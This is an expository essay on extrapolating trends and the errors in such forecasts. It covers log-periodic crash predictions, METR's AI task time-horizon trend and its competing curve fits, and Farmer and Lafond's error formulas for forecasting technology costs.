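Laloux, Potters and colleagues disclosed a failed log-periodic forecast in *Are Financial Crashes Predictable?* (1999). In May 1995 Sornette told Jean-Pierre Aguilar, a fund manager and one of the paper's co-authors, that log-periodic analysis pointed to a crash in Japanese government bonds at the end of that month. Aguilar bought $1 million of options that would pay off if prices fell. The crash did not happen, and the fund avoided a loss only through careful trading. Sornette and a colleague later publicised a successful bet on the market fall of October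 1997, which Sornette and Johansen say made a 400 percent profit. Laloux and colleagues objected that the published account left out the earlier failure, and that one success in two attempts proves nothing.

They also looked for the pattern in the S&P 500 without fitting a curve. The gaps between its main lows from 1994 to August 1997 were 403, 182 and 97 days, each about half as long as the one before. At that rate, the next low was due about 48 days later, and it came after 44, when the market fell in October 1997. By the same pattern, another low should have followed about 20 days later, but it never came. A forecaster who stopped checking in October would have counted a success, although the lows are supposed to keep getting closer together until the critical date.

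Anders Johansen later argued that Japanese bonds had in fact fallen in 1995, though gradually. Laloux and colleagues, in *Reply to Johansen's comment*, answered that the theory is interesting only if something sudden happens at the critical date. The population forecast has much the same difficulty.

In *A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes* (2001), the economist James Feigenbaum used daily changes in the S&P 500 before the crash of October 1987 to test whether the pattern could be due to chance. With data up to September 1987, only one of 20 simulated random walks had an oscillation as strong as the real one. When he left out the last year or so of data, five of 20 did, and the best fit put the crash in June 1986, two weeks after the shortened data ended. The equation also fitted the months before a small fall he picked at random, a drop of 0.84 percent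 in December 1985.

Sornette and Johansen had a good answer to the last point. The 1985 fit had an exponent of 3.53, far outside the range they accept, so they would never have used it to predict a crash. They were less convincing about the missing year. They said that the data closest to the critical date are the most informative, and that their own published predictions had used data ending no more than a few months before it. Feigenbaum, in *More on A Statistical Analysis of Log-Periodic Precursors to Financial Crashes*, stressed that the shortened data still covered most of the supposed pattern. If the method needs data from the last few months of a years-long bubble, it gives little warning.

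The best evidence for the method comes from two tests that Sornette and Johansen describe. In one, they and their colleagues fitted the equation to fifty randomly chosen 400-week stretches of the Dow between 1910 and 1996. Six fits met their criteria, and all six came before the falls of 1929, 1962 or 1987. They had not known about the 1962 fall beforehand. The other test used 1,000 artificial series generated by GARCH, a standard statistical model in which calm and turbulent periods alternate. Only two of these series met the criteria.

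So the pattern probably wouldn't appear in just any series of prices. But six fits before three crashes is a small sample, and Feigenbaum pointed out that the artificial series had far fewer crashes than real markets. The comparison rules out only one model of ordinary price movements. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2010) checked 11 crashes in Hong Kong's Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2008. The fitted constants fell within the ranges that Johansen and Sornette specified for only seven crashes, although a fit could have predicted the large fall of 2008.

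### How well the data fix the date

Even when a log-periodic pattern is genuine, fitting it may not determine the critical date. Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, measured how much the fit worsens when each combination of constants changes. Small changes in some combinations ruin the fit, but others, which they call "sloppy", can change a lot and barely affect it. The critical date is among the sloppiest constants. A forecaster can move it a long way, adjust the timing of the oscillations to compensate, and get almost as good a fit. This undermines the hope that the oscillations would pin down the date, although Brée and colleagues found that they made it slightly more precise.

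They then tested the method under ideal conditions, using artificial data made by adding noise to an exact log-periodic curve. They matched the noise to that of the Hang Seng before its 1987 crash, a period the equation fits unusually well. Averaged over 1,000 artificial series, the estimated date converged on the true date about 60 trading days before it. But a real forecaster has only one series, and the standard deviation of a single estimate was about half the time remaining. With 60 trading days left, a 95 percent range would run from the present day to about 120 trading days ahead.

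Researchers usually estimate the uncertainty by changing where the data begin and end and seeing how far the critical date moves, as Johansen and Sornette did for population. Brée and colleagues object that the date moves because the data barely constrain it, and that the amount it moves need not match the true uncertainty. Their simulation doesn't apply directly to a short series of population estimates. If the proportion were the same, a forecast made in late 1999 for 2052 would have a standard deviation of about 26 years. That figure doesn't account for the chance that population was not following a log-periodic curve.

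### Sealed forecasts

Sornette's group at the Swiss university ETH Zurich responded to suspicions of cherry-picking by testing its forecasts publicly. In *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009) made forecasts for four assets but at first published only a digital fingerprint of each document, a code that would change if anyone altered the text. They promised to reveal every forecast on a date fixed in advance, whether or not it had succeeded. Each forecast gave a window with a 90 percent probability of containing the end of a bubble, and a narrower window with a 60 percent probability.

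The group opened the documents in May 2010 and judged the results as follows:

| Asset | What happened | The group's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Brazilian share index | Growth stopped within the window; an 11 percent fall began about two weeks after it | Success |
| Gold | A 13 percent fall began within the window | Success |
| European corporate bonds | Growth slowed one to two months before the forecast | The bubble had already ended |
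| Cotton | A 12 percent fall within the window, then a strong recovery | Partial success or failure |

This was a much better test than fitting curves to famous crashes, and the group reported the weak results along with the good ones. But the group had not defined success beforehand, a problem it acknowledged and left for later work. When the documents came out, a change of regime could mean a sharp fall, a plateau or slower growth, and the group used several measures to decide whether one had occurred. Gold set new records later that month and kept rising until September 2011, so the end of its bubble was at most a pause.

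Four forecasts would be too few to establish much even with a strict definition. To show that the method beats chance, the group would also have needed to know how often randomly placed windows of the same length contain a fall or slowdown of the same size. Such changes are common in share and commodity prices, and the wider window for gold was almost eleven months long.

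## Choosing between curves that fit the same data: the length of tasks AI can do

In 1960, an exponential and a hyperbola would have given similar forecasts of world population for 1990 but completely different ones for 2026. A reader who saw only one of them could not have known how much the 2026 forecast depended on the choice of curve. A forecaster should say which other curves fit the data about as well and what date or level each one implies. The choice hardly matters if the results are close together, but the forecast range has to cover them if they are decades apart.

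### Comparing curves on past data

Extra constants improve almost any fit, so statisticians often compare curves using a score that charges for each one. The two most common are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC):

AIC = 2k − 2 × ln(L)

BIC = k × ln(n) − 2 × ln(L)

Here k is the number of constants, n is the number of data points, and L is the likelihood, the probability of the data if the fitted curve were true. Lower scores are better. Under AIC, an extra constant lowers the score only if it makes the data at least 2.7 times as probable. BIC is stricter when there are more than seven data points. With 26 points, an extra constant has to make the data about five times as probable.

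Analysts can also compare hindcasts, but both methods test curves only where there are data. Two curves that almost coincide over the observed period will get almost the same score, however far apart they are later. The near-tie between stacked logistic curves and a log-periodic curve for the number of famous AI systems came from such a score. A hindcast is a harder test, but it covers only the years that the analyst held back, so a curve that predicts two years well may still be useless for the next twenty.

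### How METR measures the length of a task

One of the most widely cited charts in AI shows the task time horizon of leading models. METR, a research nonprofit, introduced it in March 2025. METR measures how difficult a task is by how long it takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (METR, 2025) reported that this time strongly predicts whether a model will succeed.

METR pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times taken in successful attempts, so if one person takes an hour and another takes four, the length is two hours. If nobody finishes the task, an expert estimates the length. An AI model attempts each task several times, and a program marks each attempt as a pass or a fail.

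To summarise a model's results in one number, METR fits a curve to them. Alexander Barry gave the equation in a March 2026 research note for METR, and it is equivalent to:

odds of success = (h / t)^b

The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, t is the length of the task, and b sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. The constant h is the 50 percent horizon, the task length at which success and failure are equally likely. OpenAI's GPT-5, for example, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80 percent horizon of 25 minutes, which implies that b is about 0.8. By this equation, GPT-5 should succeed at 87 percent of tasks a tenth as long as its 50 percent horizon and 13 percent of tasks ten times as long.

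The horizon measures task length by how long a human expert takes, not by how long a model can work on its own. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. An even chance of success overall doesn't mean an even chance on each task. On tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

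This equation is a logistic curve, but it describes how one model's success falls as tasks get longer. It does not imply that horizons will level off over time. METR gets the trend by plotting each leading model's horizon against its release date. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) note in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, a statistical study of the method, that METR does not use the release dates to calculate the horizons. The growth is therefore an observed pattern, and they do not dispute that it has been exponential.

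### Three ways to continue the trend

METR's original data showed the longest horizon doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. METR defends the exponential because it fitted models released up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It rejects a logistic curve because growth has shown no sign of slowing and because small changes in early data produce very different ceilings. METR is right about the ceilings, but that uncertainty is a reason to include the logistic and report a wide range of ceilings.

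The doubling time has not been constant either. In a January 2026 note for METR, Thomas Kwa, who co-wrote the original paper, said that horizons had grown about sixfold in the nine months since the paper came out. Doubling every seven months would have multiplied them by only 2.4. METR already suspected in March 2025 that progress had sped up in 2024, but it had only six models to judge from.

Later that January, METR (2026) released a revised task set with more long tasks, which gave a faster growth rate for recent models. After another update on 20 February, according to the newsletter *AGI Progress Journal*, METR's doubling time was 183 days over the whole period but 123 days since 2023, with a confidence interval of 100 to 149 days. In a year, a five-hour horizon grows to about 20 hours at the slower rate and about 39 at the faster one. So even someone who is sure that growth is exponential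 has to decide which period to extrapolate.

In a February 2026 paper, other critics fitted a sigmoid, or S-curve, to METR's data and found that its inflection point had already passed, whereas METR had put any inflection far in the future. They also proposed a model in which basic abilities and reasoning abilities improve at separate rates, and overall growth reaches an inflection point in the near future. Their concern is reasonable, since recent growth could come from a new wave of progress that will fade as earlier ones did. But the ceiling is, as usual, hard to estimate from early data, and small changes in the fit can move the inflection point a long way. The critics said they wanted to show how fragile the exponential forecasts were, not to offer a rigorous forecast of their own.

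One argument for faster-than-exponential growth comes from the definition of the horizon. An AI that could do everything a person can do would succeed at tasks of any length, so its horizon would be infinite. An exponential never reaches infinity, so the doublings would have to speed up at some point. Kwa calls this a good argument. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), Ajeya Cotra of METR adds that very long projects are mostly bundles of shorter tasks. If AI agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, teams of them might handle projects of any size. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a long project benefit from understanding all of it, and dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months.

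AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published in April 2025, used a curve of this type. The argument from infinite horizons doesn't show when the speed-up should begin or how strong it should be. Kwa points out that in the same group's later model, changing one constant, which sets how much harder or easier each doubling is than the last, can move the predicted arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2050.

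A simple calculation shows why the data aren't yet enough to choose between the curves. Suppose the longest horizon is five hours, roughly what METR measured for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, and is doubling every four months. It might keep doubling at that rate, follow a logistic curve with a ceiling of 100 hours, or grow so that each doubling takes 10 percent less time than the one before.

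| Months later | Logistic, ceiling 100 hours | Exponential | Each doubling 10 percent quicker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 6 | 13 hours | 14 hours | 15 hours |
| 12 | 30 hours | 40 hours | 52 hours |
| 24 | 77 hours | 320 hours | 2,100 hours |
| 36 | 96 hours | 2,560 hours | 19 million hours |

According to Kwa, METR's error bars have usually been about a factor of two in each direction, and wider for the newest models. After a year, all three curves are within a factor of two of one another. Two years after that, one curve gives a horizon of a little over two working weeks, another gives more than a working year, and the third will become infinite in four months. If each doubling in the third curve took 5 percent less time than the one before, instead of 10 percent less, the horizon would become infinite after 80 months instead of 40, but the first three doublings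 would take only about half a month longer.

At its inflection point, a logistic curve is also only a factor of two below the exponential it followed early on, so the trend could pass that point before any single model's measurement clearly showed it. Analysts can detect the slowdown more easily by combining many models, but only if they know the earlier growth rate, and that rate has changed.

Jonas Moss re-analysed the data in February 2026 and concluded, in the title of his LessWrong post, that "METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories". Nguyen and Fithian list the post among the statistical critiques. A careful forecaster at that time would have published all three curves and given each a probability.

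### What later measurements ruled out

On 14 January 2026, Cotra had published a forecast that the longest 50 percent horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with a 20 percent chance that it would be below about 15 hours and a 20 percent chance that it would be above about 40. Starting from five hours, the horizon would have to double about every five months to reach 24 hours, every seven and a half months to reach 15, and every four months to reach 40. The range from 15 to 40 hours therefore covered most of the disagreement about which stretch of the past to extrapolate.

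Within weeks, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. The confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra did not take the number literally. The results on individual tasks were more persuasive. Of the 19 software tasks that METR thought would take a person more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 solved 14 at least some of the time and four reliably. On 5 March, Cotra wrote that the January forecast already looked much too conservative. Cotra now guessed that the horizon would be over 100 hours by the end of the year, if anyone could measure it.

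METR had warned since May that its figures above 16 hours were unreliable, and measuring longer time horizons required new tasks. On 20 November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, an update based on a new set of tasks. Some would take people far longer than any in the old set, and others are more open-ended. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, citing The Information, reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

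If a working week is 40 hours, the horizon is well past Cotra's January median and close to the top of the January range, but less than half the March guess. METR may still measure a stronger model from 2026, but so far the January range has been more accurate than the March guess. One surprising model with a very wide error bar was good evidence that the median was too low, but weak evidence for quadrupling it.

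The November result is strong evidence that growth had not passed its inflection point by early 2026. The *AGI Progress Journal* gives a horizon of 394 minutes (about six and a half hours) for GPT-5.2, which METR added to its chart that February. If growth had stopped accelerating by then, the ceiling would be at most 13 hours on a logistic curve and 18 on a Gompertz curve. GPT-6 Astra's horizon is more than twice as long as either ceiling. But the critics' paper was not a forecast, and their broader point still holds, because a logistic curve with a ceiling of a few hundred hours would look much the same so far.

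The original seven-month trend did badly too. From five hours, it would have reached only about 16 hours after a year. The paper had extrapolated that trend to predict that AI would reach a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, in 2030, and Kwa had regarded this as one of the paper's most important numbers. Reaching 167 hours from 40 takes only about two more doublings, which would happen by mid-2027 at the November rate and by early 2028 even at the old rate.

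It is less clear whether the update supports growth faster than exponential. The doubling time has fallen from about seven months to 3.6, which a single exponential can't explain. But 3.6 months is about 110 days, well inside the interval that METR gave in February for models since 2023. The record is consistent with one change of pace around 2023 or 2024 and steady doubling since. If each doubling were quicker than the last, the rate in November should have been faster than in February, and there is no clear evidence that it was.

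Progress also fell behind AI 2027's specific curve early on. A commenter on *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a LessWrong thread about GPT-5, read the scenario's chart as showing an 80 percent horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5's was 25 minutes that August, and Barry's note implies that even Opus 4.6 had reached only a little over an hour by February 2026. The scenario's writers have since become more confident in it for a different reason. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues from METR's work at Anthropic that AI's speedup of AI research is five months ahead of the scenario. That claim is about the cause of progress, so the curve's miss doesn't refute it, but it also doesn't show that the curve is right.

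### How much the measurements can bear

All of this assumes the horizons are accurate enough to show a trend. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested the effect of uncertainty in human completion times. METR treats each task's length as exactly known, even when only a few people finished it or none did. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would make every horizon 2.3 times too high or too low. Counting failed human attempts as evidence that a task is long would raise horizons by 28 to 47 percent, but the doubling time moved by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis.

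These results fit together because multiplying every horizon by the same number moves the line up or down without changing its slope. The slope changes only if the error grows or shrinks with task length. Suppose METR's times were right for five-hour tasks but double the true times for 40-hour tasks. A measured rise from five hours to 40 in a year would then really be a rise from five hours to 20, or two doublings instead of three. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have assigned its stronger professionals to its harder tasks, which could make the error vary with task length, but this can't be tested with the public data.

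Long tasks also have the least reliable timings. In the January revision, METR had human times for only five of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. Barry found that 80 percent of such estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. The longest estimates are probably too high on average, because an unusually high estimate is more likely to contain an upward error. Correcting for this might lower the newest horizons by about 30 percent, but Barry could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60 percent.

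The choice of success curve also matters. In one test, Barry changed the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. The model's 50 percent horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though its results had improved. When a model fails a few easy tasks, the fitted curve slopes more gently, which also raises the predicted success on very long tasks. Removing the publicly available tasks lowered the same model's horizon to about seven hours.

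Barry compared about eleven ways of drawing the curve by leaving out one family of similar tasks at a time and predicting its results. The version with the same slope for every AI model did best, and several others did nearly as well. On mathematical puzzles, *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compared METR's curve with one in which success decays exponentially with human time. Both curves gave almost the same ranking of AI models and horizons of similar size. Tests like these help place each point on the chart, but they do not compare ways of continuing the trend.

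### Whether equal multiples are equal progress

On METR's chart, going from three minutes to 30 looks the same as going from 30 minutes to five hours, because each is a tenfold rise. Nguyen and Fithian checked whether the two steps are equally hard for AI. They used results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models to estimate each task's difficulty from which models solved it, then compared that difficulty with how long the task takes humans. Difficulty rose with human time over most of the range but hardly changed between about two and 30 minutes, so a model needed much less improvement to get from three minutes to 30 than from 30 minutes to five hours.

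This affects the trend so far less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian also gave each model an ability score that doesn't depend on converting difficulty into hours. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). So METR's line seems to be a good record of ability on these tasks, although its labels in minutes and hours are less exact than they look.

The future shape of the curve depends partly on how the time a task takes people relates to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in principle why difficulty should keep rising steadily beyond the longest tasks they studied, which took about 30 hours. If 100-hour tasks are hardly more difficult than 40-hour ones, the horizon will rise sharply with little improvement in AI, and growth will appear faster than exponential. If difficulty rises steeply instead, the same improvement will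 look like the top of an S-curve.

Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, goes further and argues that no measure of AI capability has equal steps, unlike a thermometer, on which one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. On that view, whether capability is growing exponentially has no definite answer, because a different scale would turn the same history into a different curve. This seems right about capability in general. Forecasters can still predict the horizon itself, as Cotra did, because hours of human work are a defined quantity and the forecast can turn out to be wrong. But a straight line on this scale doesn't prove that capability as a whole will grow in the same way.

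### From test tasks to real work

METR designs its tasks to be self-contained, with clear instructions and a result that a program can check. Most jobs are messier, and experienced employees know things about their organisation that a new one has to learn. METR therefore compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire or outside contractor could do in two hours. It has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they perform substantially worse when people judge the whole piece of work than when automatic tests do.

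Horizons differ between kinds of work. Kwa reports that they are similar for mathematics but 40 to 100 times shorter for using a computer by looking at the screen. For making coffee in the real world, Claude 4.5 Sonnet had a horizon of about two minutes. METR found similar exponential trends in several fields, which suggests that the doubling time may carry over to other kinds of work better than the horizon. But the time a task takes a person doesn't always predict whether a model will succeed. When OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs, the price of a job, which should roughly reflect the hours it takes, did not correlate with the success rate.

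The recent speed-up may apply mainly to programming and mathematics. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found an acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in those two fields. Developers have trained models heavily in both, partly because a computer can check the answers. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work that is harder to check.

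METR's November update included some of that harder-to-check work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), relaying a report in MIT Technology Review, describes two of the new tests. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two that lead Epoch AI's capability index, on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

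*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) is the most direct challenge. It compares METR-style horizons with data on how well AI does research work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80 percent success, the METR-style horizon for the same models was 33 times as long as the one inside OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one inside Google. For the best models available on 1 September, Naam put the METR-style horizon at 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about nine minutes.

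Naam inferred the long horizons in this comparison from the models' scores on Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks; METR did not measure them. The choice of 80 percent also makes the gap look larger. If a fifth of the tasks that researchers hand to an agent are impossible for reasons unrelated to length, such as a missing file, no AI can reach 80 percent at any task length. Kwa makes a similar point about 99 percent horizons, which would be zero for every model if 2 percent of METR's tasks were faulty.

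The gap is much smaller near 50 percent. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed an estimated 46 percent of the two-to-four-hour research tasks that staff gave them in October. This suggests a 50 percent horizon of between two and three hours, compared with about 40 hours on METR's tasks. A forecaster who used METR's chart as a guide to research work would still have overestimated the horizon by a factor of more than ten.

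For extrapolation, growth matters more than the size of the gap, because a constant gap would leave the doubling time unchanged. Naam reports that OpenAI's internal 80 percent horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend implies. OpenAI's other figures suggest faster growth. Its agents succeeded on 23 percent of the two-to-four-hour tasks in March and twice that share in October. If success falls off with task length as it did for GPT-5, the 50 percent horizon inside OpenAI doubled about every 3.8 months, almost the same as METR's rate. This estimate is rough because it assumes GPT-5's value of b, and because researchers may have changed which tasks they delegated as they learned what the agents could do.

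## How large the errors of past extrapolations have been

Even a forecast that uses the right type of curve will be somewhat wrong, because real trends don't follow a curve exactly. Errors usually grow with the number of years ahead, so a forecast for 2056 needs a wider margin of error than one for 2030. The margin should widen about as fast as errors have grown in past forecasts of the same kind. Checking this requires a record of past errors, which some researchers have built by running hindcasts on old data and others by scoring published forecasts.

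### A formula for the error

In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) derived a formula for how far an exponential forecast is likely to miss and tested it on thousands of hindcasts. They gathered yearly costs for 66 technologies and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen, including transistors, solar panels, DNA sequencing, beer, milk and many industrial chemicals. The cost of DNA sequencing fell by more than half in an average year, and the cost of milk by about 2 percent.

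They assumed that the logarithm of a technology's cost follows a random walk with drift. Each year it changes by a fixed drift, which is the trend, plus a random shock whose typical size is K. If K is 0.10, the cost typically ends the year about 10 percent above or below where the trend would have taken it. The next year's change starts from there, so the effect of each shock is permanent.

Suppose a forecaster averages m past yearly changes to estimate the drift, then extends the trend t years ahead. The forecast can miss for two reasons:

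- **Future shocks.** Even if the estimated drift is exactly right, t new shocks will push the cost off course. The variances of independent shocks add up, which gives t × K^2.
- **A misjudged slope.** The average of m noisy changes has a variance of K^2/m. The forecaster repeats this error in every year of the forecast, which multiplies the error by t and its variance by t^2, giving K^2 × t^2/m.

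The future shocks have nothing to do with the past ones that distorted the slope, so the two variances also add up:

variance of the error = K^2 × (t + t^2/m)

A misjudged slope and future shocks contribute equally to the error when a forecast looks as far ahead (t) as its data go back (m). When it looks further ahead, the misjudged slope contributes more. More data reduce the error from the slope but not the error from future shocks.

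For example, with 15 years of data, yearly noise of 10 percent and a forecast 30 years ahead, the bracket is 30 + 900/15 = 90, and the standard deviation is 0.10 × √90, or about 0.95. This is an error in the natural logarithm, so one standard deviation is a factor of e^0.95, or about 2.6, in either direction. About a third of outcomes should fall outside that range, and a 95 percent range would be a factor of about 6.5 each way.

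The same formula works for a quantity that grows, such as computing power per dollar. At 20 percent growth a year, the quantity takes just over five years to grow by a factor of 2.6, so it could easily cross a threshold five years earlier or later than forecast. At 3 percent growth a year, the same error would move the crossing date by 32 years.

The usual way of fitting an exponential gives a much narrower range. It draws a straight line through the logarithms and assumes that the quantity always returns to that line, so with 15 readings scattered around the line by 10 percent, it gives a typical error of only about 28 percent after 30 years. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk made better forecasts on average, especially for the first few years.

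The 10 percent noise in the example is probably too low for something that grows by 20 percent a year. In Farmer and Lafond's data, technologies that improved faster were also noisier, and the line they fitted implies noise of about 16 percent at that growth rate. With that much noise, the typical error after 30 years is a factor of about 4.5, or eight years in the predicted date.

### Correlated shocks

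Good years also tend to follow good years. Farmer and Lafond allowed for this by letting each year's shock carry over a share, θ, of the fresh noise from the year before. Shocks that come in runs cancel out less often, so the errors get larger:

variance of the error = K^2/(1 + θ^2) × [(1 + θ^2 + 2θ(m − 1)/m) × (t + t^2/m) − 2θ]

When θ is zero, this formula reduces to the simpler one. Farmer and Lafond set θ to 0.63. The table shows the results of both formulas for 15 years of data and 10 percent noise.

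| Years ahead | Share of variance from the misjudged slope, independent shocks | Typical error, independent shocks | Typical error, correlated shocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | factor of 1.3 | factor of 1.4 |
| 10 | 40% | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.7 |
| 20 | 57% | factor of 2.0 | factor of 2.5 |
| 30 | 67% | factor of 2.6 | factor of 3.6 |
| 50 | 77% | factor of 4.4 | factor of 7.4 |

With both corrections (noise of 16 percent and correlated shocks), the typical error after 30 years is a factor of nearly eight. For a quantity growing by 20 percent a year, that shifts the forecast date by about 11 years, more than twice the shift in the first calculation.

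### How well the formula did

Farmer and Lafond tested the formula at every possible point in each technology's history, using the six most recent years of costs to forecast every later year in the record. This gave 8,212 hindcasts, 6,391 of them for 20 years ahead or less. They divided each error by the technology's noise so they could pool steady technologies with erratic ones.

Over the first 20 years, the errors grew with the number of years ahead much as the formula predicts. But the version with independent shocks predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. The version with θ at 0.63 matched them well, but Farmer and Lafond had chosen that value to make it match. When they estimated θ from the individual technologies and averaged the results, they got about 0.25, which fitted noticeably worse. The match is still good evidence for how errors grow, since adjusting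 one constant could not have made the formula fit at 20 different forecast horizons, but it is weaker evidence for how large the errors are.

The hindcasts also had an advantage that a real forecaster lacks, because Farmer and Lafond used each technology's whole record to decide whether it was improving. The 13 technologies they dropped include crude oil, maize and nuclear power, whose cost went up. Someone extrapolating a promising early trend cannot know whether the technology will end up among the 53 they kept or the 13 they dropped. However, Farmer and Lafond point out that their data are crude. For example, a recent television is a much better product than an early one. They expect that cleaner data would give smaller errors.

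Most of the evidence on forecasts of more than 20 years comes from a single record, the cost of milk in the United States. Only six of the 53 records are long enough to test such forecasts. Based on the record lengths that Farmer and Lafond list, those six supply 1,821 hindcasts, of which 1,431 are for milk. The other five records cover transistors, memory chips, solar panels, magnesium and aluminium, and none of them allows a test of more than 34 years. Farmer and Lafond report that including these longer forecasts hardly changed their results, but this is mainly evidence about milk.

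### When the trend itself changes

The formula assumes that the drift never changes. It covers a trend that wanders, but not one that changes functional form, for instance by approaching a ceiling or speeding up.

World population grew very smoothly in the 1950s, by about 1.9 percent a year. Suppose a forecaster in 1960 had ten years of data with yearly noise of 0.2 percent. Because the simpler formula estimates future error from past noise, it gives a standard deviation of only about 4 percent for 2020. Growth at the 1950s rate would have produced about 9.3 billion people by then, some 17 percent more than the actual 7.9 billion, so the forecast would have missed by about four standard deviations.

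Farmer and Lafond did not model such breaks, but some of the technologies they studied went through them, so the observed errors include their effects. They conclude that breaks are not large and common enough to make forecasting impossible. The hindcasts support this conclusion for forecasts of a typical technology's cost 10 or 20 years ahead. Over longer periods, breaks have more time to occur and there is much less data. Farmer and Lafond also mention studies that found computers improving faster than exponentially over long spans, and suggest that a constant rate of improvement may be a reasonable approximation only for 50 years or less.

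A forecaster who suspects that a trend has recently changed has to decide how much of the earlier data to use. *From Sputnik to Starship*, a 2026 study of space launch costs, found signs that progress sped up around 2010. Its central scenario therefore assumes that the mass sent into orbit will keep growing by 13.3 percent a year, the average since then, which would cut the cost of launching a kilogram from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040. The study also sensibly tries growth rates averaged over the last 10 and the last 30 years. Starting at the break makes sense if the old trend is over, but it leaves about 15 years of data for a forecast of about 15 years. If the formula applies, error in estimating the slope then contributes half of the variance.

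### Whether a better rule reduces the errors

Forecasters can extrapolate a cost from cumulative production as well as from calendar time. In 1936 the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that the cost of making aeroplanes fell by a constant percentage each time the total number ever built doubled. Wright's law is attractive because it suggests a cause, namely that manufacturers learn by making things. Researchers use the name "Moore's law" for the rival rule that costs fall by a constant percentage each year, after the similar trend in computer chips.

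Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, compared six forecasting rules on 62 technologies with 10 to 39 years of data each. The rules were Wright's law, Moore's law, a version of Wright's law with a one-year delay, a rule based on annual production, and two rules that each combined two of the others. They fitted each rule to the data before a given year, forecast the later years, and repeated this for every possible starting year, which gave 37,745 forecast errors.

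The rules did almost equally well. Wright's law did best, and Moore's law was close behind. The rule based on annual production did worse on short forecasts, and a rule that combined annual and cumulative production did worse on long ones, probably because its extra constant made it too flexible. Nagy and colleagues dropped the sixth rule, which combined time with cumulative production, because it made large, erratic forecast errors even though it fitted the past well.

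Each error is the square root of the difference between the base-10 logarithms of the forecast and actual values. It started at 0.16 to 0.19, depending on the forecasting rule, and rose by about 0.025 for each year ahead. This means the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of roughly 1.5 after 10 years and 3 after 20. Errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between rules, so knowing how erratic a technology is helps a forecaster more than finding a slightly better equation.

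Wright's and Moore's laws perform so similarly because production usually grows exponentially. If the total number built doubles every three years, a cost that falls by a fixed percentage with each doubling also falls by that percentage every three years, so the two rules give the same forecast.

Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, worked out the error formula for Wright's law and tested it on 51 products and technologies. In slightly simplified notation:

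variance of the error = K^2 × (t + (t^2/m) × f^2/(p^2 + s^2))

Here p is the average past growth of cumulative production, s measures how much that growth varied from year to year, f is its future growth, and K is the noise left after allowing for production. If production keeps growing steadily at its old rate, f equals p, s is zero, and the formula is the same as for Moore's law. The more production growth varied in the past, the easier the slope is to estimate and the smaller the error. If production grows twice as fast as before, the part of the variance due to the slope quadruples.

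Wright's law did only slightly better than Moore's law because production had grown too smoothly for it to gain much. Lafond and colleagues found even this small advantage using the actual production figures for the forecast years, which a real forecaster would also have to predict. Wright's law is more useful for estimating what would happen to costs if a government paid for faster production, provided that production really does cause costs to fall.

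The details of the rule can matter more for a new technology. *The structure of technological learning*, a 2026 study of the machines that make hydrogen from water, varied the assumptions about whether manufacturers learn from other regions and other versions of the technology. Several defensible assumptions gave materially different future costs, even with the same fall in cost per doubling. So Nagy and colleagues' result, that the choice of rule hardly matters, may not hold for technologies with little history to constrain the forecasts. Tsai and colleagues say in their review that no extrapolation method is generally accepted as the best.

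### Extrapolation against expert judgement

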